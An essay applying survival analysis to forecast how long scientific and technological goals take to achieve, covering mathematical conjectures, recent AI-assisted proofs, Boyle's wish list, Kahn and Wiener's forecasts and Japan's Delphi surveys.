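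Statisticians call this *left truncation*, or late entry. A case comes under observation only some time after its start, and cases that finished earlier never appear. If a goal joins the list at age a, its contribution has to be a probability for goals that were still open at that age. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) gives the standard correction, which is to divide by S(a). An achieved goal then contributes f(t)/S(a), and an unmet one contributes

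S(t) / S(a)

With a constant hazard this equals e^(−h(t − a)), so the goal adds t − a years to the exposure instead of t. The Kaplan–Meier calculation counts the goal as under observation only from age a onwards.

Suppose that the three oldest unmet goals on the invented list, now aged 80, 100 and 120, were added when they were 60 years old. Removing the 180 years in which the list could not have recorded their success reduces the exposure from 655 years to 475. The hazard rises to 5/475, or about 1.05% a year, and the mean falls from 131 years to 95. The Kaplan–Meier curve also changes, because only seven goals were under observation just before year 20, five before year 35 and four before year 50. Its estimates become 0.86, 0.69, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.27, and the median falls from 90 years to 70.

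Alligon and colleagues tested the same error in a simulation where patients entered at random ages and anyone whose event came before entry was left out. The true median was 25 years. Ignoring late entry gave an estimate of 31, while the corrected method gave 24.4. They also warn that the correction works badly when very few patients are under observation at young ages. One early event then causes a large drop in the curve, and the error carries through to the end because each later estimate is a multiple of the earlier ones.

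William Farr described a closely related error in 1843. He observed that bishops live longer than curates, but that a clergyman has to survive long enough to become a bishop. Sylvestre, Huszti and Hanley (2006), in *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?*, found the same kind of error in a well-known claim that actors who win an Academy Award live almost four years longer than their peers. The original analysis had counted the years before the award as years lived as a winner. After they corrected this, the advantage was about one year and was not statistically significant. The question remains open for actors because a later follow-up, *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, again found a gap, this time of 3.5 years, in a simple comparison of average lifespans.

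A problem has to stay unsolved for some time before it becomes known as a great unsolved problem, so counting those early years makes the rate of solution look too low. If the forecaster knows when each problem joined the list, counting from that year removes this part of the bias that fame causes. Lists compiled from memory seldom include that date, and without it the forecaster can't tell how many early years to leave out.

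## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures come closer than most technological goals to having the records these methods need. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think may be true but haven't proved. It usually has a known year of publication, and a proof or counterexample resolves it. Mathematicians also keep lists of conjectures that are still open.

In *New Scientist* in December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used how long 18 solved problems had taken to forecast when somebody would solve P versus NP. P versus NP, which Stephen Cook stated precisely in 1971, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland gave it a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024.

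*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) recounts readers' objections to the estimate. One wrote on the magazine's website that "their method of estimation looked only at problems that actually were solved", while another defended the method. In a reply in the magazine, D. Bolton separately objected that past waiting times are a good guide only if mathematicians solve problems at the same pace as before, and that there are now many more mathematicians, with computers and more earlier results to build on.

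### 144 conjectures, solved and open

Hisano and Sornette, at ETH Zurich, redid the calculation with the open problems included. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and looked up the year each was stated and the year of any proof or disproof. They dropped 16 because they couldn't establish the dates. Mathematicians had solved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

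They then compared two curves, one for how long the 60 solved conjectures had taken and one for the ages of the 84 open ones. Both depend on how fast people pose new conjectures. The number on the list had grown by about 2% a year, which triples it every 55 years and is close to the growth of the world's population. Let a be this growth rate and h a constant hazard. The number of conjectures posed t years ago is then proportional to e^(−at), so the solved ones have durations with a density proportional to

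e^(−at) f(t), which is proportional to e^(−(a + h)t)

If the number of conjectures posed each year grows at rate a, and S(t) is the probability that a conjecture is still open after t years, then the ages of the open conjectures have a density proportional to e^(−at) S(t). With a constant hazard, the waiting times of the solved conjectures have the same distribution. With growth of 2% and a hazard of 1% a year, both groups average 33 years, although the true mean wait is 100 years. Right truncation lowers the average for the solved conjectures, and its effect is stronger here because most conjectures on the list are recent. Even if the hazard were close to zero, the solved conjectures would average no more than 50 years.

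When Hisano and Sornette plotted all the data, the curves didn't fit this pattern well. They suspected that many conjectures with short or medium durations were missing, so they removed every duration under 20 years. The two curves then nearly coincided, except at the four longest durations, and they took this as a sign that the hazard is roughly constant.

Hisano and Sornette estimated the hazard by simulating lists of conjectures, with new conjectures arriving 2% faster each year and random times to proof, and looking for the settings that best reproduced the real data. The best-fitting constant hazard was 0.01 a year. A shorter calculation gives almost the same answer. If the list grows at a steady rate a and the hazard is h, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at h/a. Hisano and Sornette matched a ratio of 42 solved to 80 open, presumably what remained after the 20-year cut,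 which gives a hazard of 0.02 × 42/80, or 1.05% a year. Using all 144 conjectures gives 0.02 × 60/84, or 1.4% a year.

If the hazard were constant, the cut would make no difference except by chance. A hazard of 1% and growth of 2% should produce about twice as many young open conjectures as quick solutions, but the cut seems to have removed 18 quick solutions and only four young open conjectures. This is probably because a new conjecture rarely gets onto Wikipedia before somebody solves it or it becomes famous for resisting proof.

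Hisano and Sornette doubted their own result. They couldn't show that Wikipedia's list was representative, and about half a dozen solved conjectures were far from the best model. They also tried three other shapes for the distribution, but couldn't distinguish them from the constant hazard using the data. Their settings imply a mean wait of about 72 years for one of these shapes, 137 years for another, and no finite mean for the third. Their abstract says there is "too little data and constraints, to allow for a meaningful conclusion". They kept the figure of 0.01 a year because a constant hazard was the simplest model they couldn't reject.

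### The forecast for P versus NP

Even so, the paper ends with a best guess of a 41% chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. Hisano and Sornette considered Arbesman and Courtland's estimate of 50% rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

Their text says that the calculation allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant hazard of 1% a year produces 41% without any growth:

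1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41

The 53 years run from 1971 to 2024. This is the right chance for somebody making the forecast in 1971. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years, and under a constant hazard those years no longer count. Only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 were left, so the chance was

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 0.11

Even if the hazard had instead started at 1% in 2012 and grown by 2% a year, the chance would have been only about 13%. At least by Hisano and Sornette's own figures, correcting the start of the forecast therefore changes the result more than adding the 84 open conjectures did. If Arbesman and Courtland also counted from 1971, the 50% figure has the same error.

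Nobody solved the problem by 2024. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed it as unsolved in December 2026. One missed date is weak evidence about the methods, because a miss was 89% likely under the corrected forecast and 50% likely under the original, which favours the correction by less than two to one.

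A constant hazard also conflicts with the idea that the longer a problem has been open, the longer it will probably stay open. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton, 2019) compares the two. If someone hears of a conjecture at a random moment in its life, when it has been open for t years, there is a 75% chance that at least a quarter of its life remains, which means at least t/3 more years. For a conjecture that is 87 years old, that is 29 years. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a slightly less than 75% chance that the conjecture stays open for those 29 years, and the gap between the two estimates is larger for older conjectures.

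The random-moment argument gives P versus NP a 50% chance, as of 2019, of being solved between 2040 and 2208, counting from 1956, when Kurt Gödel described the problem in a letter to John von Neumann. Lipton admits that the argument depends on the moment being random, and that his co-author on the blog heard of the problem at a quite different point in its history. Data on old conjectures could settle whether the argument holds, but few conjectures are old enough.

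### A longer half-life

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, made its own list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal reports that the Kaplan–Meier curve for these conjectures is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which is a hazard of about 0.6% a year. Hisano and Sornette's hazard of 1% a year implies a half-life of 69 years. The chance of a solution within ten years is 9.5% at Hisano and Sornette's rate and 5.8% at Bergal's.

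Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. With 42 solutions, the standard error is about 15% of the estimate, so 0.6% lies well outside the range around 1% that chance would usually produce. The methods may explain part of it. Hisano and Sornette had to estimate growth in the number of conjectures and build it into their model, whereas that growth doesn't bias a Kaplan–Meier curve as long as old and new conjectures are equally hard. Hisano and Sornette's results also hint that 1% is too high. Growth of 2% and a hazard of 1% should make their curves fall by 3% a year after the 20-year cut, but the curves fell by about 2%.

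AI Impacts got its figure by fitting an exponential to the points on the curve with a spreadsheet function, instead of dividing solutions by exposure. This is a weakness because such a fit can give a point based on very few old conjectures as much influence as one based on a hundred. AI Impacts also had to leave out the last point, at 750 years, because the curve had reached zero there and the function can't take the logarithm of zero.

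Bergal lists several possible biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the hazard look too high. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make it look too low. Recently solved conjectures may also be easier to remember than those solved long ago. She therefore limits the result to conjectures that people remember as notable, and suggests it could inform a prior for theoretical problems in AI to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

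Both estimates use conjectures taken from Wikipedia, so they share any flaws in its selection. A half-life of roughly 70 to 120 years is a fair summary for famous conjectures up to about 2020. The average conjecture in a research paper may have been resolved much faster, or forgotten without anybody trying to prove it.

### Years and effort

A year of work on a conjecture involved far fewer people in 1850 than in 2010. If the chance of a proof depends on how much work mathematicians do, calendar years are a poor measure of how long a conjecture has withstood attempts to prove it.

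Suppose that effort has grown by 2% a year and that the hazard has grown with it. Measured in years at today's level of effort, a conjecture of age A has received

(1 − e^(−0.02A)) / 0.02

A conjecture posed 100 years ago has received the equivalent of 43 years of work at today's level of effort, only about a third more than the 32 years received by one posed 50 years ago. If the chance of a solution is now 1% a year, it averaged only 0.43% a year over the last century. Using that average as a forecast would underestimate the current chance by more than half.

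The correction is smaller if mathematicians have spread out over more problems. Hisano and Sornette assume in their model that each mathematician poses the same number of conjectures on average, so the number of conjectures grows as fast as the profession. If so, the number of people per conjecture may have changed little, and years would be a reasonable unit for measuring how long conjectures stay open. But attention isn't evenly divided, and a famous problem with a million-dollar prize may have gained people while obscure ones lost them.

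In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number of conjectures on the list grew by 2% a year, but the number of solutions grew by 3.5%. With a constant hazard, the two should eventually grow at the same rate. The difference could mean that the hazard for each open conjecture was rising by about 1.5% a year, doubling every 46 years. It could also mean that Wikipedia's editors remember recent solutions better than old ones. Hisano and Sornette say they would need a more realistic model of how conjectures arise before they could detect any rise in mathematicians' productivity. They also think world population, their stand-in for the number of mathematicians, probably understates the growth of the profession.

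### A test set up in advance

A forecaster can avoid many of these biases by fixing a list of open conjectures first and then waiting to see which are solved. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* describes a test of this kind that Sempere began in 2023. He collected 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, with the year of each, and plans to exclude any that turn out to have been solved by November 2022. Fame still influenced which conjectures he included, but solutions found after he made the list could not.

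For each conjecture, he used Laplace's rule of succession to calculate the chance of a solution by a given year. Under this rule, a problem that has been open for n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year. He then simulated how many of the 206 conjectures would be solved. The table shows his 90% ranges beside the numbers expected under the two constant hazards.

| Years from the start | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Expected at 1% a year | Expected at 1/170 a year |
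|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

Laplace's rule predicts more solutions because it gives young conjectures a high chance of being solved. It gives a 30-year-old conjecture a chance of about 3% in the next year, three times Hisano and Sornette's rate. After three years, the predictions overlap too much for the number of solutions to distinguish between them, unless it is very high or very low. After ten years, they would be easier to tell apart.

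Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of Laplace's rule if the number fell outside its 99% range. The first count was due in 2026, but his page still showed no result that August. The three years fortunately ended before AI systems began to solve famous problems. The five-year count will reflect the effect of AI as well as the accuracy of the rule.

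### AI and the old hazard

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed so many problems that they have become an informal test for AI. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them in 2023. By August 2026 his website listed 565 as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

The first successes were modest, and some involved problems that had already been solved. At Christmas 2025 two young enthusiasts announced that an AI model had solved one of the problems, but within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. The team had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Those nine had been recorded as unfinished durations although they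 were complete, an error that overstates how long mathematicians took to solve them.

Harder problems followed. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The Clay Institute had not yet decided whether to award its prize.

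Experts who follow these problems closely misjudged how soon they would be solved. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, in 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months. He also warns that a proof checked in Lean may prove something slightly different from the intended theorem if someone translated the statement incorrectly, and he expects human readers to need time to understand the new proofs and, if necessary, repair them.

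The Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list fixed in 2000, give a rough measure of the change in how quickly problems are solved. TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* (2026) notes that people solved one of them in 26 years, while AI will have solved two in three months if the claims hold. One solution in about 160 problem-years is a hazard of roughly 0.6% a year, and at that rate six open problems would yield about 0.01 solutions in three months. Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, relaying the BBC, says that people have not verified OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, with the same certainty as the Riemann proof. The Riemann proof alone would be surprising at the old rate, but choosing a three-month period because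 it was eventful exaggerates the change.

Survival analysis can handle a hazard that changes on a known date. The analyst splits the exposure, which is the total time conjectures were open, at that date and divides the number of solutions in each period by that period's exposure. A conjecture posed in 1946 and solved in May 2026 then adds almost 80 years of exposure to the first period and a few months to the second. The old data still measure how fast people solved conjectures without such systems, but the new hazard has to be estimated from the new period, which is short.

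### Successes without a denominator

Most of the evidence from the new period consists of announcements, so it has the same fault as Arbesman and Courtland's 18 solved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They call announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried, how often, or at what cost.

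Successes can also go unannounced. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says several sources have made him virtually certain that AI companies are holding back breakthroughs in cryptography. If he is right, the public record will date the solutions to some problems too late.

The research organisation Epoch AI addressed the missing denominator by using a fixed list of conjectures. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. Each had to merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the result of every attempt by five models. Each model had one try at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6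 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, the model solved five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single attempt can easily miss a problem the model can solve. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining conjectures, produced no solutions. Someone who saw only the five solutions would not know about these failures.

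The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a known theorem missing from the Lean library.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI doesn't know how many attempts outsiders made, so we can't calculate a success rate per attempt. But estimating a hazard requires only the number of conjectures, the time they were open and the number solved. At 1% a year, 68 conjectures would produce about 0.17 solutions in three months, a hundredth of the actual number.

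This is strong evidence that the old hazard no longer applies to problems of this kind. The choice of conjectures can't explain the result, since Bloom fixed the list before the solutions appeared. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years. At the same pace, half the list would be solved in about seven months, but the 51 remaining conjectures may be harder than the 17 already solved. Many of the solutions also came out together, after work of unknown length. Erdős's problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where, according to Quanta Magazine, language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. Seven of Bloom's choices concern Sidon sets, a kind of set of numbers, so one new idea might settle several at once.

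The old rate would give P versus NP about a 1% chance of being solved in the coming year. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP are different. The result does not settle P versus NP, and Anthropic wrote in its notes that no human mathematician had checked its proof (NDTV, *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026). Aaronson nevertheless wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". He gave no date or probability, and too few problems of comparable difficulty have been solved to calculate a probability.

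## Lists of goals written down in advance

Sempere chose his 206 conjectures, and Bloom his 68, before anyone knew which ones mathematicians would solve. Forecasters can do something similar for technology by finding old lists of hopes or predictions and checking what became of every item. Later success can't affect which goals are on such a list, so the failures are still counted. This also avoids right truncation, because a goal that takes 200 years to reach is on the list from the start.

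Lists written in advance also make the arithmetic easier. All the goals on a list start on the same date, and none drops out before the day of the check. The share of goals met within t years, F(t), is therefore the number met by then divided by the number of goals on the list.

Even when a list is fixed in advance, its writer chooses which goals to include and how precisely to describe them, and a judge decides decades later what counts as success. Survivorship bias can also affect which lists are known today, since people are more likely to rediscover an old list if it looks prophetic.

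### Two studies of medical research

Medicine has the clearest comparison between following goals forward and looking back from successes, because one research group did both. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues took 101 papers published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, each claiming that its findings promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. The researchers checked how far each idea had got by October 2002.

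| Stage reached by October 2002 | Ideas, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| In wide use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

In *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (2008), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started with treatments that had each been found effective in a very widely cited clinical study, and traced each one back to its first description. The median delay between first description and that study was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44 years.

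In the first study, 95% of promising discoveries had not led to a licensed treatment after roughly 20 years. The second study's typical delay of about 24 years applies only to discoveries that did lead to a treatment, so the discoverers of a promising molecule can't use it to estimate their chance of success. The typical delay can't be estimated from the first study, because it has only five licensed treatments, all of which had to arrive within 23 years to be counted. It also doesn't show whether the other 96 ideas had failed or were merely slow.

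Together the two studies give only a rough estimate of the share of discoveries that will eventually succeed, because the endpoint is a licence in one study and a famous trial in the other. If half of the eventual successes come within 24 years, the five licences are a little under half of the final total, so about a dozen of the 101 discoveries would succeed. The 24-year median is probably too short because it comes from successes alone, and a longer median would make the eventual share somewhat higher.

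### Robert Boyle's wish list

In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle, a founding Fellow of the Royal Society, wrote down 24 things he hoped science would achieve. They range from "the art of flying" to varnishes that give off perfume when rubbed. After about 360 years of results, judges still disagree about which of these goals have been achieved.

*A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle*, a blog post, concludes that people have achieved almost everything on the list in some form. The author of another blog, Bede's Journal (2010), judges the list more strictly and jokes that the only progress towards Boyle's "gigantick dimensions" has been the elevator shoe. Four of the goals show how much the judgement of whether a goal has been achieved depends on how it is read.

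| Boyle's goal | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| To prolong life | Met: life expectancy was about 35 years in Boyle's England, and the world average is now over 70. | Unmet: most of the gain comes from fewer deaths in childhood, and people still age. |
| To recover youth, or at least some marks of it, such as new teeth and hair colour | Met: dentists fit false teeth, and anyone can buy hair dye. | Unmet: neither makes a person younger. |
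| To cure diseases at a distance, "or at least by Transplantation" | Met: surgeons transplant organs. | Unmet: in Boyle's day the word could mean moving a disease out of the patient into an animal or a plant. |
| To build a ship that sails with all winds, and one that can't sink | Met: ships with engines can ignore the wind. | Unmet: they still sink. |

The Royal Society interpreted the third goal generously in its press release *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010), which includes organ transplants among Boyle's "extraordinary" predictions.

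The other 20 goals need judgement too, but suppose both judges give credit for the same ten. These are flying, working under water, faster growth from seed, changing one metal into another (in nuclear reactions), altering species (by genetic engineering), parabolic and hyperbolic lenses, light and hard armour, a way to find longitude at sea, powerful drugs, and the perfumed varnish. The ten they reject include a universal solvent, a perpetual light and the healing of wounds at a distance. The strict judge then counts 10 of the 24 goals as met, or 42%, and the generous judge counts 14, or 58%.

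The exposure method from earlier shows what this does to the estimated wait. Take 1665 as the date of the list, so that each unmet goal has been open for 361 years. John Harrison's marine timekeeper proved itself in a sea trial of 1761–62, surgeons began to use ether in 1846, the Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the Aqua-Lung for divers dates from 1943. Those four waits average about 200 years. If that holds for all the goals that people met, the strict judge's exposure is

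10 × 200 + 14 × 361 = 7,054 years

which makes the mean wait about 705 years. The generous judge has 14 × 200 + 10 × 361 = 6,410 years of exposure and 14 achievements, and gets about 458 years. Changing the verdict on four goals therefore shortens the estimate by a third. Errors in the dates matter less, because if the met goals really took 250 years on average, both estimates rise by only 50 years.

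By the 1760s, a hundred years after Boyle wrote the list, people had met perhaps three of the 24 goals (13%), and only longitude is a clear case. Most of the successes came after 1840, when far more people were doing research, so counting calendar years makes the goals look harder than they are, as it does for old mathematical conjectures.

Ferlier (2018), writing for the Royal Society, reports that Boyle copied most of the goals from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who had died in 1626. Boyle had no reason to copy anything that people had achieved since Bacon's time, so the list leans towards goals that people had already tried and failed to achieve. Counting from the 1660s, when the goals joined Boyle's list, avoids the late-entry error but doesn't remove this bias towards difficult goals. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the list is famous partly for how much of it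 came true. Ferlier describes a post about it as one of the most popular on the Society's blog, and a list consisting entirely of magical cures would probably have attracted fewer readers.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a military strategist who became a leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to assess each one, and described the results in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

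Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that experts graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 meant the innovation had happened, a 3 meant it might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant the forecast was simply wrong. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 did. Because a 1 meant a "truly remarkable" prediction and a 2 merely a good one, the average mixes how impressive a forecast was with whether it came true, and one expert's 1 could offset another's 3.

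The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they judged successful. They agreed least about vaguely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any new exercise class could satisfy.

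The overall result doesn't depend much on the panel. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, marked the same list himself by a deliberately strict standard and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000. Another 25% were close, so a lenient judge could have reported 74%. He marked the list because the panel's result was much lower than the scores he was used to seeing. Forecasts by him and his colleagues had scored about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his own, though people who mark their own forecasts have a reason to be generous.

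Albright's experts judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but no more than about half in any other field. He attributes the gap to trends that were already visible in 1967, when computing equipment was steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) similarly argues that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected more than people achieved, and that only electronics progressed faster than such projections.

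Albright's explanation for the 80% covers innovations that become possible once equipment is cheap enough. So although AGI is software, the 80% applies to it only to the extent that AGI mainly needs more computing power rather than new ideas.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident about their list. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind it. Muehlhauser considers weaker readings of this statement but concludes that they probably expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000, about twice as many as actually did.

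Three years before their book, Gordon and Helmer (1964) published a larger exercise for RAND, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviews the 82 experts' predictions. The experts were right about artificial organs and automatic translation, but one expected armies to lift enemy troops off the ground by controlling gravity. Bauman gives examples but doesn't count how many predictions came true, so her review can't supply a base rate. She also counts experiments on mice as progress towards putting information directly into human brains, and partial credit like this makes scores hard to compare.

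### Japan's national surveys

The largest lists come from Japan. Its government has used the Delphi method about every five years since 1971 to ask experts when they expect hundreds of developments, called topics, over the next 30 years. Panels of experts later sort the topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) mention new data from a twelfth survey in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*.

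*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives the number of topics in each of the first five surveys. The results after about 20 years, except those in the second row, come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a report by 未来工学研究所, a Tokyo research institute that helps to run the surveys. For the second row, the institute's chart gives 63% as partially realised, but the counts in *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues) show that this 63% includes the fully realised topics.

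| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In the 1992 survey, 10% of the goals were met, or 68% if partial results count. That gap is much wider than the one between the two judges' assessments of Boyle's list. Kuwahara and colleagues count a topic as partially realised if people have achieved one of its several parts, or if it sets no measurable standard and its success is open to interpretation.

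At the end of 2009, for example, the panels gave partial credit to a 1992 topic about artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process. The experts had forecast it for 2017, so it appears on Yokoo's list of 13 topics that arrived more than five years early, all of which were only partially realised. The first column of percentages is the right one for a forecaster who wants to know when people will fully reach a goal, although it probably leaves out some goals that people had met in every way that mattered.

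The first two rows also flatter the forecasts. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, from the government institute that took over the surveys, explains that the panels scored only 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. They included every topic that the experts had expected by 1991, but they included later ones only if people had already achieved them. This puts survivorship bias back into a list that had been free of it. If the 114 missing topics were all unmet, as the rule implies, the share realised at least partially falls from 64% to

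0.64 × 530 / 644 = 53%

and the share fully realised falls from 28% to 23%.

NISTEP seems to have done the same with the second survey, scoring 549 of the 656 topics. According to NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), 13 of the 33 energy topics had forecast dates after 1997, and one of those, power from hot underground rock, arrived early. Excluding the other 12 leaves 21 topics, which matches the number in the table by Kuwahara and colleagues. Of all 656 topics, 17% were fully realised after 20 years and 53% at least partially.

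Even after this correction, the share fully realised falls from 23% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. This doesn't necessarily mean that technology slowed down. The institute found that experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey within about ten years, but only 2% of those in the fifth, so the later lists contained few easy targets. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use a technology. These topics depend on society as well as engineering, and they often earned only partial credit.

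Results varied widely between fields. In the second survey, people had fully realised 42% of the information topics, twice the average, which agrees with Albright's result for computing. They had at least partially realised 17 of the 18 topics in space development, but only five of the 21 in energy. NISTEP points out that governments usually run space projects as national programmes. Some of the space topics may therefore have described projects that a government already intended to fund, which would make them closer to plans than to ambitions.

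Yokoo reports that by the end of 2009 people had at least partly realised about 70% of the topics from all five surveys. The fully realised share grows over time, but the unmet 30% hardly shrinks. Yokoo suggests that these topics are either out of reach for decades or no longer worth pursuing. This looks like a survival function that levels off because some goals will never be met, although a few decades are too short to distinguish impossible goals from ones that take much longer.

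Adding up the surveys also counts some goals more than once, because later surveys repeat topics from earlier ones. Of the 1,072 topics in the sixth survey, 380 were identical to topics in the fifth. A treatment to stop cancer from spreading appears in the second survey with a forecast of 1993, in the fifth with forecasts of 2007 and 2011, and in the ninth with a forecast of 2023. An unmet goal can therefore count as a failure several times, while people have no reason to list a goal again once it has been met. Forecasters should count each goal once, using the date of the first survey that included it.

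未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) later partly addressed this. It covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, counting those that continued from the sixth to the seventh only once. From the fifth survey, it includes only 147 topics that earlier panels had judged unmet. The institute's staff first searched press releases and news articles, then asked a network of specialists about the unclear cases, and then consulted experts in each field. They also found that about 70% of the topics had been realised, again including partial results.

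### The share of goals people reach

The results are easier to compare if each is converted into the constant hazard that would produce it, h = −ln(1 − F(t))/t.

| List | Years followed | Share met | Constant hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising medical discoveries, licensed | About 21 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japanese topics, fully realised | 20 | 10–28% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Japanese topics, including partial results | 20 | 63–71% | 5–6% |
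| Kahn and Wiener's innovations | 33 | 45–49% | 1.8–2.0% |
| Boyle's wish list | About 360 | 42–58% | 0.1–0.2% |

People met about the same share of Kahn and Wiener's innovations in 33 years as of Boyle's wishes in 360. If all the lists contained goals of similar difficulty, the share met would rise steadily with time, but it doesn't. The main reasons are probably how the writers chose their goals and how little research people did in Boyle's time.

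Kahn and Wiener chose innovations that they thought were on their way. They put 25 less likely ones in a second list and ten radical possibilities in a third, and said they didn't expect any of those ten by 2000, "or perhaps ever". Albright's 45% applies only to the first list. The Japanese experts also mostly considered developments that they could imagine within 30 years. Choosing goals this way favours those that are nearly within reach. Boyle listed things that people had wanted for generations and still couldn't do, which favours goals that many people had already failed to achieve.

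If partial results don't count, the hazard rates range from roughly 0.2% a year for promising discoveries and old dreams to 2% for likely innovations. At those rates, people would meet 4% to 33% of goals within 20 years, 6% to 45% within 30 years, and 18% to 86% within a century.

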